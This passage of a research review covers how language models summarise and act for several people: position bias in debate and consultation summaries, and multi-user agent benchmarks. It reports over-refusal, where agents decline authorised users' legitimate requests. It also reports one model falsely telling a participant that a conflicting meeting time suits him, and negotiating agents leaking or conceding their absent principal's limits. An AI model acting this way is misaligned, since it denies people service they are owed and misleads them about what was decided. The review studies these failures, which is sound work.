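The logit keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. A negative $\beta_1$ with a positive $\beta_2$ gives a curve that falls from the start and then flattens or rises again, the U shape familiar from recall tests. Four of the five models had both. For GPT-5, $\beta_1$ was significant at −0.84 but $\beta_2$ was not, which suggests a mild decline through the debate. The published coefficients imply these scores:

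| Model | One step: start | One step: middle | One step: end | Two-level: start | Two-level: middle | Two-level: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

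Some of the emphasis on early speakers may be warranted, because the member who drafted a report and the main spokespeople of the political groups usually speak early in a parliamentary debate. But their importance can't explain why Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured the end of the same debates, or why the Claude models' preference for early speakers shrank when only the method of summarising changed.

Cunningham and colleagues also told the models to give equal attention to all speakers. This did not significantly change the order effect in any model, but it made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall, with the implied score at the start of a debate falling from 0.50 to 0.32. The reason is unclear, though a short summary that mentions all 25 speakers may say too little about each.

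### Summarising by speech and then by theme

The right-hand half of the table shows the remedy that worked, called two-level hierarchical summarising. The model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings for the issue, position, argument and proposal. It then writes one summary for each heading, covering all the speeches, and combines these into an account of the debate.

This flattened the curve in all five models, but some of the gain in equality came from treating early speakers worse. This was clearest in Haiku 4.5, whose implied score fell by 0.09 at the start of the debate and rose by only 0.03 in the middle. Sonnet 4 did better, losing 0.08 at the start and gaining 0.08 in the middle, where there are more speakers to benefit.

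The thematic step is essential. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a simpler version without it, in which the model summarised each speech and then combined the summaries directly. They describe hierarchical summarising in general as a cure for the order effect, but by their own coefficients this version deepened the U shape in the two small models. For Phi-4, the implied score was 0.55 at the end of a debate and 0.08 in the middle. One plausible reason is that the model still has to read 25 short summaries in a row, so it can still neglect those in the middle.

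Current systems may need the remedy less than the five models in the parliamentary study, which all date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 study *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* tested the effect of position in other tasks and found the most severe bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. When models reasoned at length before answering, their performance hardly depended on where information appeared. GPT-5's flatter curve fits that pattern.

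### Language and political group

Fidelity was also lower for speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of articles as a stand-in for the amount of training text in each language. The effect of language was smaller than the effect of speaking order.

Contrary to expectation, the penalty remained when the models worked from the official English translations. A weak grasp of a language such as Estonian can't be the whole cause, because the models didn't have to read it. The official translations often passed through an intermediate language and may have lost content. The scoring could also contribute to the penalty, because it always compares the reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and the tool that does this probably works less well for rare languages. These possible causes make the penalty weaker evidence of unequal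 tracking than the result on order.

The gap between political groups is harder to attribute to measurement. After controlling for speaking order, the Claude models represented left-of-centre groups more fully than others. Phi-4 had the same lean, but it was visible only in hierarchical summaries because the one-step summaries left out too many speakers from every group. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning that the models left out more of what the other groups said rather than distorting it more.

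Groups may differ in how they speak as well as in what they believe, and a speech full of concrete proposals is easier to summarise than one full of procedural complaints. A swap test could separate the effect of the speech from the effect of the speaker's group label by attributing the same speech to a speaker from a different group. If the summary then kept less of the speech, the label would be the cause.

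### Meetings and customer calls

Research on workplace conversations says less about who gets left out. No study of meeting summaries seems to have compared people by speaking time, seniority or gender. The nearest evidence on speaking time comes from call centres. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, had 20 models summarise 2,500 real calls. They labelled every turn in a call, and every statement in its summary, by speaker and by 14 other features. For each feature, the gap between call and summary is

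$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of turns with label $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the share of summary statements with it.

For speakers, the average gap was 0.148. In a call between two people, one person's share of the summary therefore differed from their share of the turns by roughly 15 percentage points. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues count this as minimal bias, and it is small compared with the gaps for other features, but someone who took half the turns could get only about a third of the summary. Turn length had the smallest gap, at 0.123, which is mildly reassuring for people who speak briefly. Early parts of the calls received more than their share of the summary.

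Nearly every summary included both speakers, but the summaries often left out specifics. On average, they kept 54% of the kinds of named detail in a call, such as case numbers and product names. A summary would probably mention Ben, but his lockable cabinet might be described only as "storage". Checking only that everyone is mentioned would miss that loss. A long prompt that described these faults one by one raised coverage by 3.6 percentage points on average, so detailed instructions may help where a bare request for equal attention doesn't.

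Results are mixed on how much the order of a conversation affects its summary. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries, mostly by small open models, of 2,773 conversations, from exchanges of about 100 words to meetings of about 10,000. Order effects were stronger in the shorter conversations, whereas in recall tests facts usually become harder to find as the text grows. *Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that summaries have a strong position bias, because earlier studies relied heavily on matching strings of words. The parliamentary study is less open to this objection because it used BERTScore, which compares meanings.

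The closest evidence on gender comes from summaries of life-story interviews. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) reports that open models emphasised work in the stories of Black women and leisure in those of white women. The models were also much less likely to identify self-awareness as a value for Black men, and larger models did not necessarily do better. Each summary covered one person, so the study doesn't show whether a model summarising a meeting would give women less space than men. It does suggest that a model can misjudge what matters to someone even when it gives them plenty of space.

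People may also change how they speak in meetings to influence the AI's notes. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) expect some attendees to time their remarks and repeat key points so that the AI records them. These tactics would work only where the order or frequency of remarks affects the summary, and they would favour people who know about them.

### Minority opinions among 1,000 responses

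A public consultation can attract thousands of people, too many for a summary to name, but each of them cares whether it includes their opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well summaries reflect individual opinions using DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions that Americans wrote on ten questions, 300 for each. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 judgements by people who had written their own opinion and then rated how well a summary reflected it. They kept another 900 judgements to test the model, which rates how well a summary reflects a given opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

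For a closer look at minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. Each model summarised all 1,000 at once. The researchers defined a minority in two ways:

- **By self-report.** Respondents said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and those who answered yes formed the minority.
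- **By content.** A program turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning and picked out the ones with few close neighbours.

The second method divides the responses into groups before looking for unusual ones. The tariff responses formed three groups (positive, negative and neutral), and the AI responses formed eight groups by topic. Within a group, each response $x$ receives a local outlier factor:

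$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{|N(x)|}\sum_{y \in N(x)} \frac{\text{density}(y)}{\text{density}(x)}$$

$N(x)$ is the set of the 20 nearest neighbours of response $x$, and density measures how closely other responses surround a given one. A factor well above 1 means the response is in a sparser area than its neighbours. For tariffs, the 10% of responses with the highest factors in each group counted as the minority.

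Both kinds of minority were generally less well represented than everyone else. For self-reported minorities, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For unusual content, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten questions, with 300 responses each, the gap for unusual content averaged 0.036 over 18 models. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of about 0.001, so chance and group size don't explain the difference.

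These gaps are small but consistent. For comparison, the overall quality scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.07. The scoring model may introduce error because its ratings correlate with people's at only about 0.48, although the next best model's correlation was about 0.20. Random errors would mostly cancel out over so many responses, but a systematic tendency to give unusual opinions low scores would not, and the random groups can't rule that out.

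Fewer than 10% of the people who met either definition of a minority met both. Many of those who reported being in a minority held common opinions and expressed them hesitantly, for instance by saying that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. One of the unusual responses came from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Leaving that detail out of a summary does the person little harm, so part of the gap may come from sensible choices about what to include.

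Neither definition covers people on the less popular side of a dispute, the most obvious kind of minority. If only 100 of the 1,000 respondents had favoured the tariffs, most of them would not have counted as unusual, because the program compared them only with each other. The study therefore gives indirect evidence of a frequency effect. A direct test would be to add the same opinion to the input 10 times, then 100 times, and compare how the summaries present it.

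The researchers compared opinions at different places in lists of 500 and 1,000, using GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, and found no consistent trend by position. This is compatible with the results from the European Parliament, because a speaker in a debate loses out if the summary omits that speaker, whereas a respondent in a consultation is covered as long as the summary includes someone else with the same opinion. Common opinions occur throughout a long list, so the position of any one copy hardly matters. Position could matter more for rare opinions, and an average over all opinions could hide that effect.

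Official documents show signs of a similar gap. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation*, Mahajan compared official summaries on two topics with the submissions to Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy, which had 2,861 participants. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the tool used to compare meanings. The poorly covered submissions were concentrated in a few areas, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. These are serious omissions for a government that wants to know why people object to its plans.

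### Fair coverage when 900 people disagree with 100

Judging whether a summary gives a minority too little space requires a standard for how much the minority should get. Suppose 900 people support a plan, 100 oppose it, and the summary has 300 words. The opponents get 30 words if each person gets equal space, but 150 if each view gets equal space and each side has one view. Under the second standard, they get 200 if they have two views and the supporters have one.

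| Rule | The 100 share one objection | The 100 have ten different objections, ten people each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space per person | 270 words for the majority, 30 for the objection | 270 words for the majority, 3 for each objection |
| Equal space per view | 150 words for each side | About 27 words for each view, including the majority's |

Three words can't explain an objection, so giving every person strictly equal space can amount to leaving small groups out. Giving every view equal space overrepresents them instead, because each opponent with a shared objection gets nine times as much space as each supporter. An organised group could gain even more by splitting one complaint into several.

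Some researchers test whether a summary reflects how many people hold each view, and others test whether it treats each side equally. Under one of the scoring instructions in *WARP* (2026), a project on summarising a population's opinions, a summary is misleading if it gives a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) aims for equal treatment of the "yes" and "no" sides of a debatable question, even though the larger side supplied over 60% of its documents on average. A reader who wants to know what the public thinks needs the proportions, but one who is weighing the arguments needs the best case for each side, however many people made it.

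A consultation partly serves both purposes, so Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want summaries to preserve minority perspectives and also match the distribution of preferences. They call this a "non-trivial demand". It is easier to meet if the space given to each view doesn't have to show how popular that view is. A summary can say that about 900 people support the plan and 100 oppose it, then give each side enough words to make its reasons clear.

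That only works if the model gets the numbers right. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found that prompts framed in terms of frequencies made opinion summaries fairer, particularly with larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) points out that smaller models may struggle to extract the frequencies. Once a model has sorted the responses, ordinary software could count them and link each claim to its source. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes such a system for 4,325 responses to an EU consultation, in which readers can trace any extracted claim to the original paragraph.

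Even accurate response counts are a poor guide to some interests. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so 900 responses may reflect a well-run campaign, and the few people a plan affects most may be easily outnumbered. If Chloe's firm had 1,000 employees and ten of them needed a step-free route, a summary could fairly cover that need in one sentence. But without that sentence, whoever plans the move would have no reason to check the entrance for steps.

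## Simulated workplaces: agents that answer to several people

An assistant that only summarises a discussion leaves the decision to its readers. If it also books meetings, controls access to salary files or negotiates with a removal firm, its mistakes about what people need affect them directly. Researchers study such mistakes in simulated workplaces, where one model acts as the assistant and other models usually play the people around it.

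The broadest of these simulations is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues used to test 26 models. It uses the weighted sum from the office example, with each user's circumstances and the rules written out. The assistant should pick the permitted action $a$ with the highest total:

$$w_1 U_1(a; C_1, p_1) + \dots + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N), \qquad a \in \mathcal{F}(C^{share}, \Pi)$$

The weights $w_i$ and utilities $U_i$ mean the same as before. $C_i$ is the private context of user $i$, such as a calendar that nobody else can see, and $p_i$ is that user's level of authority. $\Pi$ is the written policy on who outranks whom and who may learn what, and $C^{share}$ is the information that the policy lets the assistant see. $\Pi$ and $C^{share}$ together determine $\mathcal{F}$, the set of permitted actions.

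Each of the three tasks fixes the weights and the rules in advance:

| Task | How people count | What the assistant must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | The higher rank prevails in a conflict | Serve a junior request at the expense of a conflicting senior one |
| Guarding a secret | Everyone on a list may have it, whatever their rank | Reveal it to anyone else |
| Scheduling a meeting | Everyone counts equally | Pick a time that a required attendee can't make |

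This gives every case a right answer. It also means Muses-Bench tests whether a model follows a stated weighting, so its results show little about how the model would weigh people's interests without one.

### One user role for everyone

The chat interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate role for each person, so the researchers put everyone's messages in the single user role and marked each with its author's name. They tried three kinds of label: an introduction such as "Ana says", a name followed by a colon, and markup tags around the message. The choice of label made little difference in the access-control task.

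Training has the same limitation. In instruction tuning, a model learns to give one good response to one user's request. Preference training then reduces human judgements to a single reward, which doesn't show whether a response suits Ana or Ben.

Separate roles might help, but better labels may not be enough on their own. Yang and colleagues tested four models on cases with conflicting requests, giving them a verified list of everyone's identity, role and rank, and a procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and fell by about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no clear change for GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o-mini. Models trained to use such a list might benefit more.

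### When instructions conflict

In the first task, between 2 and 10 people of different ranks give the assistant instructions at the same time. The instructions include requirements that software can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when the instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3's accuracy dropped less, from 94.2% to 91.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's dropped much more, from 86% to 62%.

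For some of the models, a control experiment points to a cause other than the obvious one, which is that they mix people up. Yang and colleagues gave four models one person's request at a time, with nobody else present. For the conflict cases, they used only the requests of the highest-ranked people.

| Model | Compatible, with others | Compatible, alone | Conflict, with others | Conflict, alone |
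|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 73.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 61.0% | 49.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0% | 66.9% | 60.2% | 71.2% |

Removing other people's messages raised accuracy in the conflict cases for Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that those messages had caused errors. GPT-5.2 did no better without them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse, so for these two models the requests in the conflict cases were probably harder to carry out. The experiment didn't include GPT-5.6-Sol, so either cause could explain its drop in accuracy.

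The same four models also faced cases in which job titles contradicted the stated ranks. Usually an intern or a junior employee had the most authority, and the prompt explained that authority came from owning the task. Three models followed the stated ranks as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on the titles. If the firm had put an intern in charge of the moving date, such a model might still side with the office manager. This salience effect is unwarranted because the prompt states explicitly whose authority comes first.

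Yang and colleagues' conjecture that models favour assertive wording or roles that appear often remains untested. None of their experiments varies how often a person writes or who comes first. The closest test is in the access-control task, where some people without permission press for an urgent answer. This pressure made little difference to the scores. But in that task a model can refuse to reveal a secret by following an explicit ban, and tone could matter more when it has to choose between two legitimate requests.

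### Who else is in the conversation

In the second task, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Some people not on the list try to get it by claiming a permission they lack, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people to whom the assistant reveals nothing. The utility score is the share of authorised people who receive what they ask for.

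Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so about four in ten authorised people went without information they were entitled to. Declining legitimate requests like this is called over-refusal. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility, so a model can protect privacy well without refusing this many people.

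To measure how much the presence of other people mattered, Yang and colleagues reran the conversations for four models with the same rule but only one person talking to the assistant. All four models served authorised people better this way. GPT-5.2 improved most, with its utility score rising from 60.3 to 99.5.

The effect on privacy varied by model. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when legitimate users were present, but it leaked to a lone attacker in 32% of conversations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users helps some models follow the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with more people present, with its privacy score falling by 20 points over a conversation with several people and by 7 with only the attacker. These results can't show whether the models lost track of who was on the list or applied it inconsistently.

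### Scheduling a meeting over someone's objection

Scheduling is the hardest of the three tasks. The assistant must find out when people are free and choose a time that suits every required attendee. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, compared with 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. GLM-5.3's success rate was 85.2% when people gave all their constraints at the start and 75.0% when they revealed some only if asked.

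In one failure, an older model, Llama-3-70B, disregarded a scheduling conflict that a participant had stated. The model proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to a group of six. Rupert replied that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of critical system maintenance. Oliver said 10:30 wasn't among his preferred times but he could make 11:00 or 13:00. The other four accepted 10:30. The model could have asked them about 11:00, which suited both Rupert and Oliver. Instead, it announced a consensus on 10:30 and told Rupert the time worked for him too.

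The final message mentions Rupert's maintenance, so the model had recorded the constraint and could retrieve at least part of it, but the constraint didn't affect the decision. Four acceptances may have outweighed one objection, or the model may have tended to end the conversation as soon as it could.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the group with a single organiser who used everyone's calendars to answer the model's questions. The participants and their constraints stayed the same, but success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across all four models. With full disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 66.4% to 89.7%. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is tracking each principal separately. This is plausible, but the model also no longer had to negotiate with several people, so easier tracking may account for only part of the gain.

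The absolute success rates depend on which models play the users, and they fell by 3 to 28 points when Yang and colleagues used a weaker one. Success also fell as groups grew from 2 to 20 people. Muses-Bench shows that models lose track of people, but it doesn't report whether this happens more to those who write early, late or rarely.

### Remembering who said what

A team's messages over several months may not fit in a context window, so many assistants use a memory system, software that extracts facts from messages, stores them and retrieves some of them when a question arrives. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Muses-Bench, tested whether such systems can distinguish between several people.

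The generated group conversations cover four fields of work and average 2.7 million tokens. Every question is tied to the person asking it, and the right answer can depend on who that is. For example, "When can I move?" would have one answer for Ana and another for Ben. Colleagues may also use the same word differently, such as "token", which means a piece of text to some people and a login credential to others.

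The table compares plain keyword search with three dedicated memory systems.

| System | All questions | Facts that changed | Ambiguous terms | Questions about "I" or "my" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 43.2% | 25.2% | 14.2% | 40.8% |
| Mem0 | 25.7% | 4.7% | 11.3% | 20.4% |
| HippoRAG | 39.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 42.9% |
| Hindsight | 46.0% | 17.8% | 37.7% | 40.8% |

Hindsight had the best overall score, but keyword search beat the study's other four memory systems. Keyword search uses the original messages, so it can't lose details by converting them into notes.

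Yang, Lai and colleagues blame two design choices carried over from products with one user. These systems treat a person's identity as a label for a separate store, when they should use it to interpret what the person says. They also settle contradictions by replacing the older statement, although two people can hold different views at the same time. If Ana asks for a move on 14 March and Ben later asks for the 21st, such a system might treat Ben's message as a correction and discard Ana's request. This recency effect would come from the software around the model.

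The relevant message failed to reach the answering model in 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system. The model received the message and still answered wrongly in only 7% to 24%. When an assistant with a long memory forgets Ben's cabinet, the fault may therefore lie in storage or search, in which case a better language model wouldn't fix it.

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a competent search-based system had already failed. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to build the memories, though GPT-5 answered the questions. The results don't separate talkative people from quiet ones or early messages from late ones.

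### Who decides how to combine preferences

Even an assistant that remembers everyone's preferences perfectly has to combine them, and reasonable methods can disagree. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gives an example in which a user and another person rate five options:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
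| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest sum, but it leaves the user with a rating of 1. Option D gives the less satisfied person a higher rating than any other option would. D has a higher weighted sum than C only if the user's weight is more than 5/3 times the other person's. Someone who saw only the choice of D might conclude that the model favours the user, when it may have been protecting whichever person would do worse.

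Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings. When the prompt didn't specify who should choose the rule, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of cases without first asking how to combine the ratings. When the user kept the choice of rule, the models almost never picked an option. Instead, they explained which option each rule would give and asked the user to choose. When the user left the choice to the model, all three always picked an option.

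When the ratings were random and the models were not told which rule to use, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest sum of ratings in 95.5% of the cases it decided, compared with 59.2% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell to 55.6% with the film ratings, so its preference for the highest sum evidently depends on the kind of case. Repeating an identical prompt changed 8% to 20% of outcomes, depending on the model.

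This is a clear example of weighing, because every rating was in the prompt and the models applied the correct rule in all 1,500 trials when told which one to use. A person could still do well with one assistant and badly with another because of a rule that nobody had chosen. The study covers two people and numerical ratings, so it doesn't show how models handle a long chat in which people describe their wishes in words.

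### When the principal is out of the room

In these workplaces, everyone can speak for themselves. By contrast, when an assistant calls the removal firm for Ana, the firm can argue and ask questions, but the assistant has only Ana's briefing to represent her.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) measures how well an absent user does in this position. In one of its two tasks, an agent buys a product for the user from a seller played by another model. If $b$ is the most the user would pay, $s$ the least the seller would accept and $p$ the agreed price, the agent's score is

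$$\frac{b-p}{b-s}$$

If Ana would pay up to £1,000 and the firm would accept £600, a price of £700 scores 0.75 and £1,000 scores 0. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always closed the deal, but they scored at or near zero. The agents did better in the other task, which was scheduling meetings for the user, but their average scores were still below 0.5. The counterparty always proposed first, which may explain part of its advantage.

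In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) examine how agents fail an absent principal. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents for phone disputes and so has a commercial interest in the problem and its remedies. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 cases, 50 for development and 25 for later testing. Most involve a counterparty who probes for private information or presses for concessions. In one of the six kinds of failure, the agent is too guarded. Most examples of this failure come from the sale of a car whose owner is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000.

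| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leak | The agent tells the buyer that the owner would accept $12,000 |
| Capitulation | The buyer threatens to leave, and the agent agrees to $11,500 |
| Weak posture | The agent mentions that the owner seems keen to sell |
| Disclosure in writing | The agent drafts a listing that reveals the minimum price |
| Exposure of third parties | Someone asks who else saw an incident, and the agent gives names |
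| Over-refusal | The owner asks for a summary of her own notes, and the agent declines |

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the development cases with three different prompts, and repeated this five times. Another model judged whether each conversation harmed the principal. Nine of the 13 models harmed the principal in at most 19.5% of conversations. The rates were higher for GLM-4.6 (46%), GPT-5-mini (53.6%), GPT-5 (71.1%) and Qwen3.5-27B (75.3%).

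These three models leaked in only 3% of conversations but over-refused in 67%. The nine better models leaked in 12% and over-refused in 14%. The worst models therefore failed their principals mainly by over-refusing rather than by giving in to the counterparty. On new cases, these three over-refused even more, and the better models leaked more often.

Li and Shi didn't run the same three models on ordinary requests from a single person, so the models may be cautious in every setting. Muses-Bench offers some evidence against this from a related model, GPT-5.2. It served 99.5% of authorised people when they were alone with it and 60.3% when others were present, so having other people present evidently triggered many of its refusals.

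### Two remedies and a trade-off

Li and Shi's first remedy is a prompt with seven rules, which they wrote after studying more than 50 failures. Under these rules, the agent should treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims it can't verify, and decline without describing what it is withholding. Its public offers must not come close to the principal's private limit. If the principal has allowed a concession under certain conditions, the agent should hold it in reserve.

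The evidence for this prompt is weaker than the headline result suggests. The paper credits it with holding Claude Sonnet to 19.4% harm, but that figure is an average over all three prompts, including the one without the rules. In a single run of each prompt, Claude Sonnet harmed the principal in 19% of conversations without the rules and 22% with them. Qwen3-32B improved from 25% to 12%, but the nine better models showed no significant change overall. The rules worsened results for models that already refused too much, such as GPT-5-mini, which went from 44% to 76%.

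The prompt also made agents suspicious of their own principals, leading them to refuse legitimate requests from them nine times in 12 further test cases. Li and Shi then added a short tag to each message, identifying its reader as the principal or a third party. Refusals fell to three, and the tag still worked when the counterparty tried to fake one.

The second remedy is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The teacher was Qwen3-32B with the seven rules in its prompt, and the main student was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each token of the student's own conversations, training moved its probabilities for that token closer to the teacher's. It did this by reducing

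$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R}\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_T(t_k)\,\log\frac{p_T(t_k)}{p_S(t_k)}$$

$R$ is the set of positions in the student's responses, and $t_1$ to $t_{20}$ are the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at position $j$. $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for those tokens. The sum is zero when these probabilities match. The student could then behave more loyally without the special prompt.

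According to the main judge, the average number of harmful conversations fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108. According to a second judge, it fell from 42.6 to 41.4. That smaller drop could easily be chance, and so could the drop in an automatic count of leaked facts. This is at best a modest improvement, since the student still failed its principal in more than a third of conversations.

Neither remedy removed the trade-off between leaking and over-refusing. More rounds of distillation reduced one but increased the other. Reinforcement learning, starting from the student with the fewest harmful conversations, raised the number of such conversations from 33 to 46. Training on 4.2 times as much data also made the student worse. Li and Shi call the trade-off a structural limit, and they see a related trade-off in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Training the previous version to withstand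 adversarial agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour, and removing that training made the new version more honest but easier to scam.

"Structural limit" seems too strong. Most of these experiments started from one small Qwen model, and other models already did better than Claude Sonnet, which Li and Shi used to mark the frontier. Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-v3.1 harmed the principal in 11% and 12% of conversations, compared with 19.5% for Sonnet. GLM-5.3's results in Muses-Bench also show that a model can protect a secret and still serve nearly everyone entitled to it.

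### Salience or deference

Agents might concede too much because of salience or deference. Salience would cause a tracking error: the counterparty's messages are recent and keep coming, while the principal's briefing moves further back in the text, so the agent may fail to use it. Deference would cause a weighing error, because preference training rewards replies that please whoever is talking to the model, which is now the counterparty.

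Li and Shi favour deference as the explanation, though their experiments don't test it against salience. They trace deference to the training that produces sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) offers the same training as a possible reason for early concessions. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes premature disclosure and a preference for agreement as habits that agents bring to negotiations. *Loyal Agents* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary sycophancy because the pressure comes from an opposing party and the principal is harmed.

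Some of the failures fit deference better. An agent that tells a buyer the owner would accept $12,000 has retrieved the owner's limit correctly but failed to keep it secret as instructed, though it may have lost track of that instruction. Pan and colleagues' finding that preference training made small models side with the user also supports this explanation, if an agent treats the counterparty as it would a user.

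If a tag naming the reader prevents most of the over-refusals, the agent had probably mistaken its principal for the counterparty. Over-refusals and concessions may therefore have different causes and need different fixes.

A third possibility is that some agents knew what the user wanted and tried to get it, but lacked the skill to bargain well. Microsoft Research also scored how carefully each agent worked, including whether it gathered information and made counteroffers. GPT-4.1 did neither in 95% of purchases. The other three models negotiated diligently in roughly 90% of purchases but still got poor prices. An explicit instruction to consult every source and advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchases, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

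Repeating the briefing just before each of the agent's replies would be an easy way to test salience. If the agent then stopped conceding, the briefing's position in the text was probably the cause. If it conceded as often as before, deference or lack of skill would be a more likely explanation.

### A neutral model that hears both sides

Models may do better when they don't have to bargain for anyone. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately for three minutes each after they had agreed on a deal, then used both interviews to propose a new one. The new deal replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

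Agreeing on a deal before discussing changes to it gives people a reason to be open. While the price is undecided, a buyer who needs the domain urgently has to hide the deadline, because the seller could use it to ask for more. After the deal, each side can refuse any change, so the buyer risks little by revealing the deadline. If the seller also wants to finish quickly, the model can suggest an early transfer that suits both.

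Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, only one side did in nine, and neither did in one. Participants with the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it, and they also considered the deal fairer. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and added terms on matters such as payment, transfer and documents. Only 12 of the original 75 deals had included terms other than price.

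The interviews also show why how often a topic comes up is a poor guide to what people want. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other topic, so an intermediary that went by frequency would have put it first. But of the 105 people whose position was clear, only 29 wanted it without reservation. Some of the mentions may also reflect the model's own ideas, since it could suggest topics itself.

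Yang and Nyarko tested one low-stakes scenario and relied on what participants reported immediately afterwards. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed. The intermediary also left the price alone, which avoided the hardest kind of conflict, because a lower price helps the buyer only by hurting the seller.

Still, GPT-4.1 did badly as a buyer's agent in Microsoft Research's test. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast suggests that a model's role can matter a great deal. In Yang and Nyarko's study, each person had the same amount of time, spoke without interruption and could veto the result. These rules protect both sides from a bad proposal, but they don't ensure that the model understood them equally well. Only one person accepted in nine of the pairs, and the study doesn't report whether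 it was usually the buyer or the seller. A consistent lean towards either would suggest that the model tracked or weighed their interests unequally.

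## How to measure unequal tracking

No published test seems to directly measure whether an assistant serves the person in the middle of a group chat less well than the other participants, but a small team could build one from existing methods.

### Cases with interchangeable parties

The office chat as written would make a poor test case because, if the plan leaves out Ben's cabinet, the cause could be his place in the chat or something about cabinets. In a good case, any of the three people could plausibly have made any of the requests. The tester writes three sets of requests, similar in length and difficulty, and randomly assigns a name to each.

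Each set needs a request that conflicts with no other (like the cabinet) to test tracking, and one that conflicts with somebody else's (like the moving date) to test weighing. Some requests should also change partway through to test updating. The assistant should not reply until the final instruction, because earlier replies would differ between versions and the later messages might no longer make sense.

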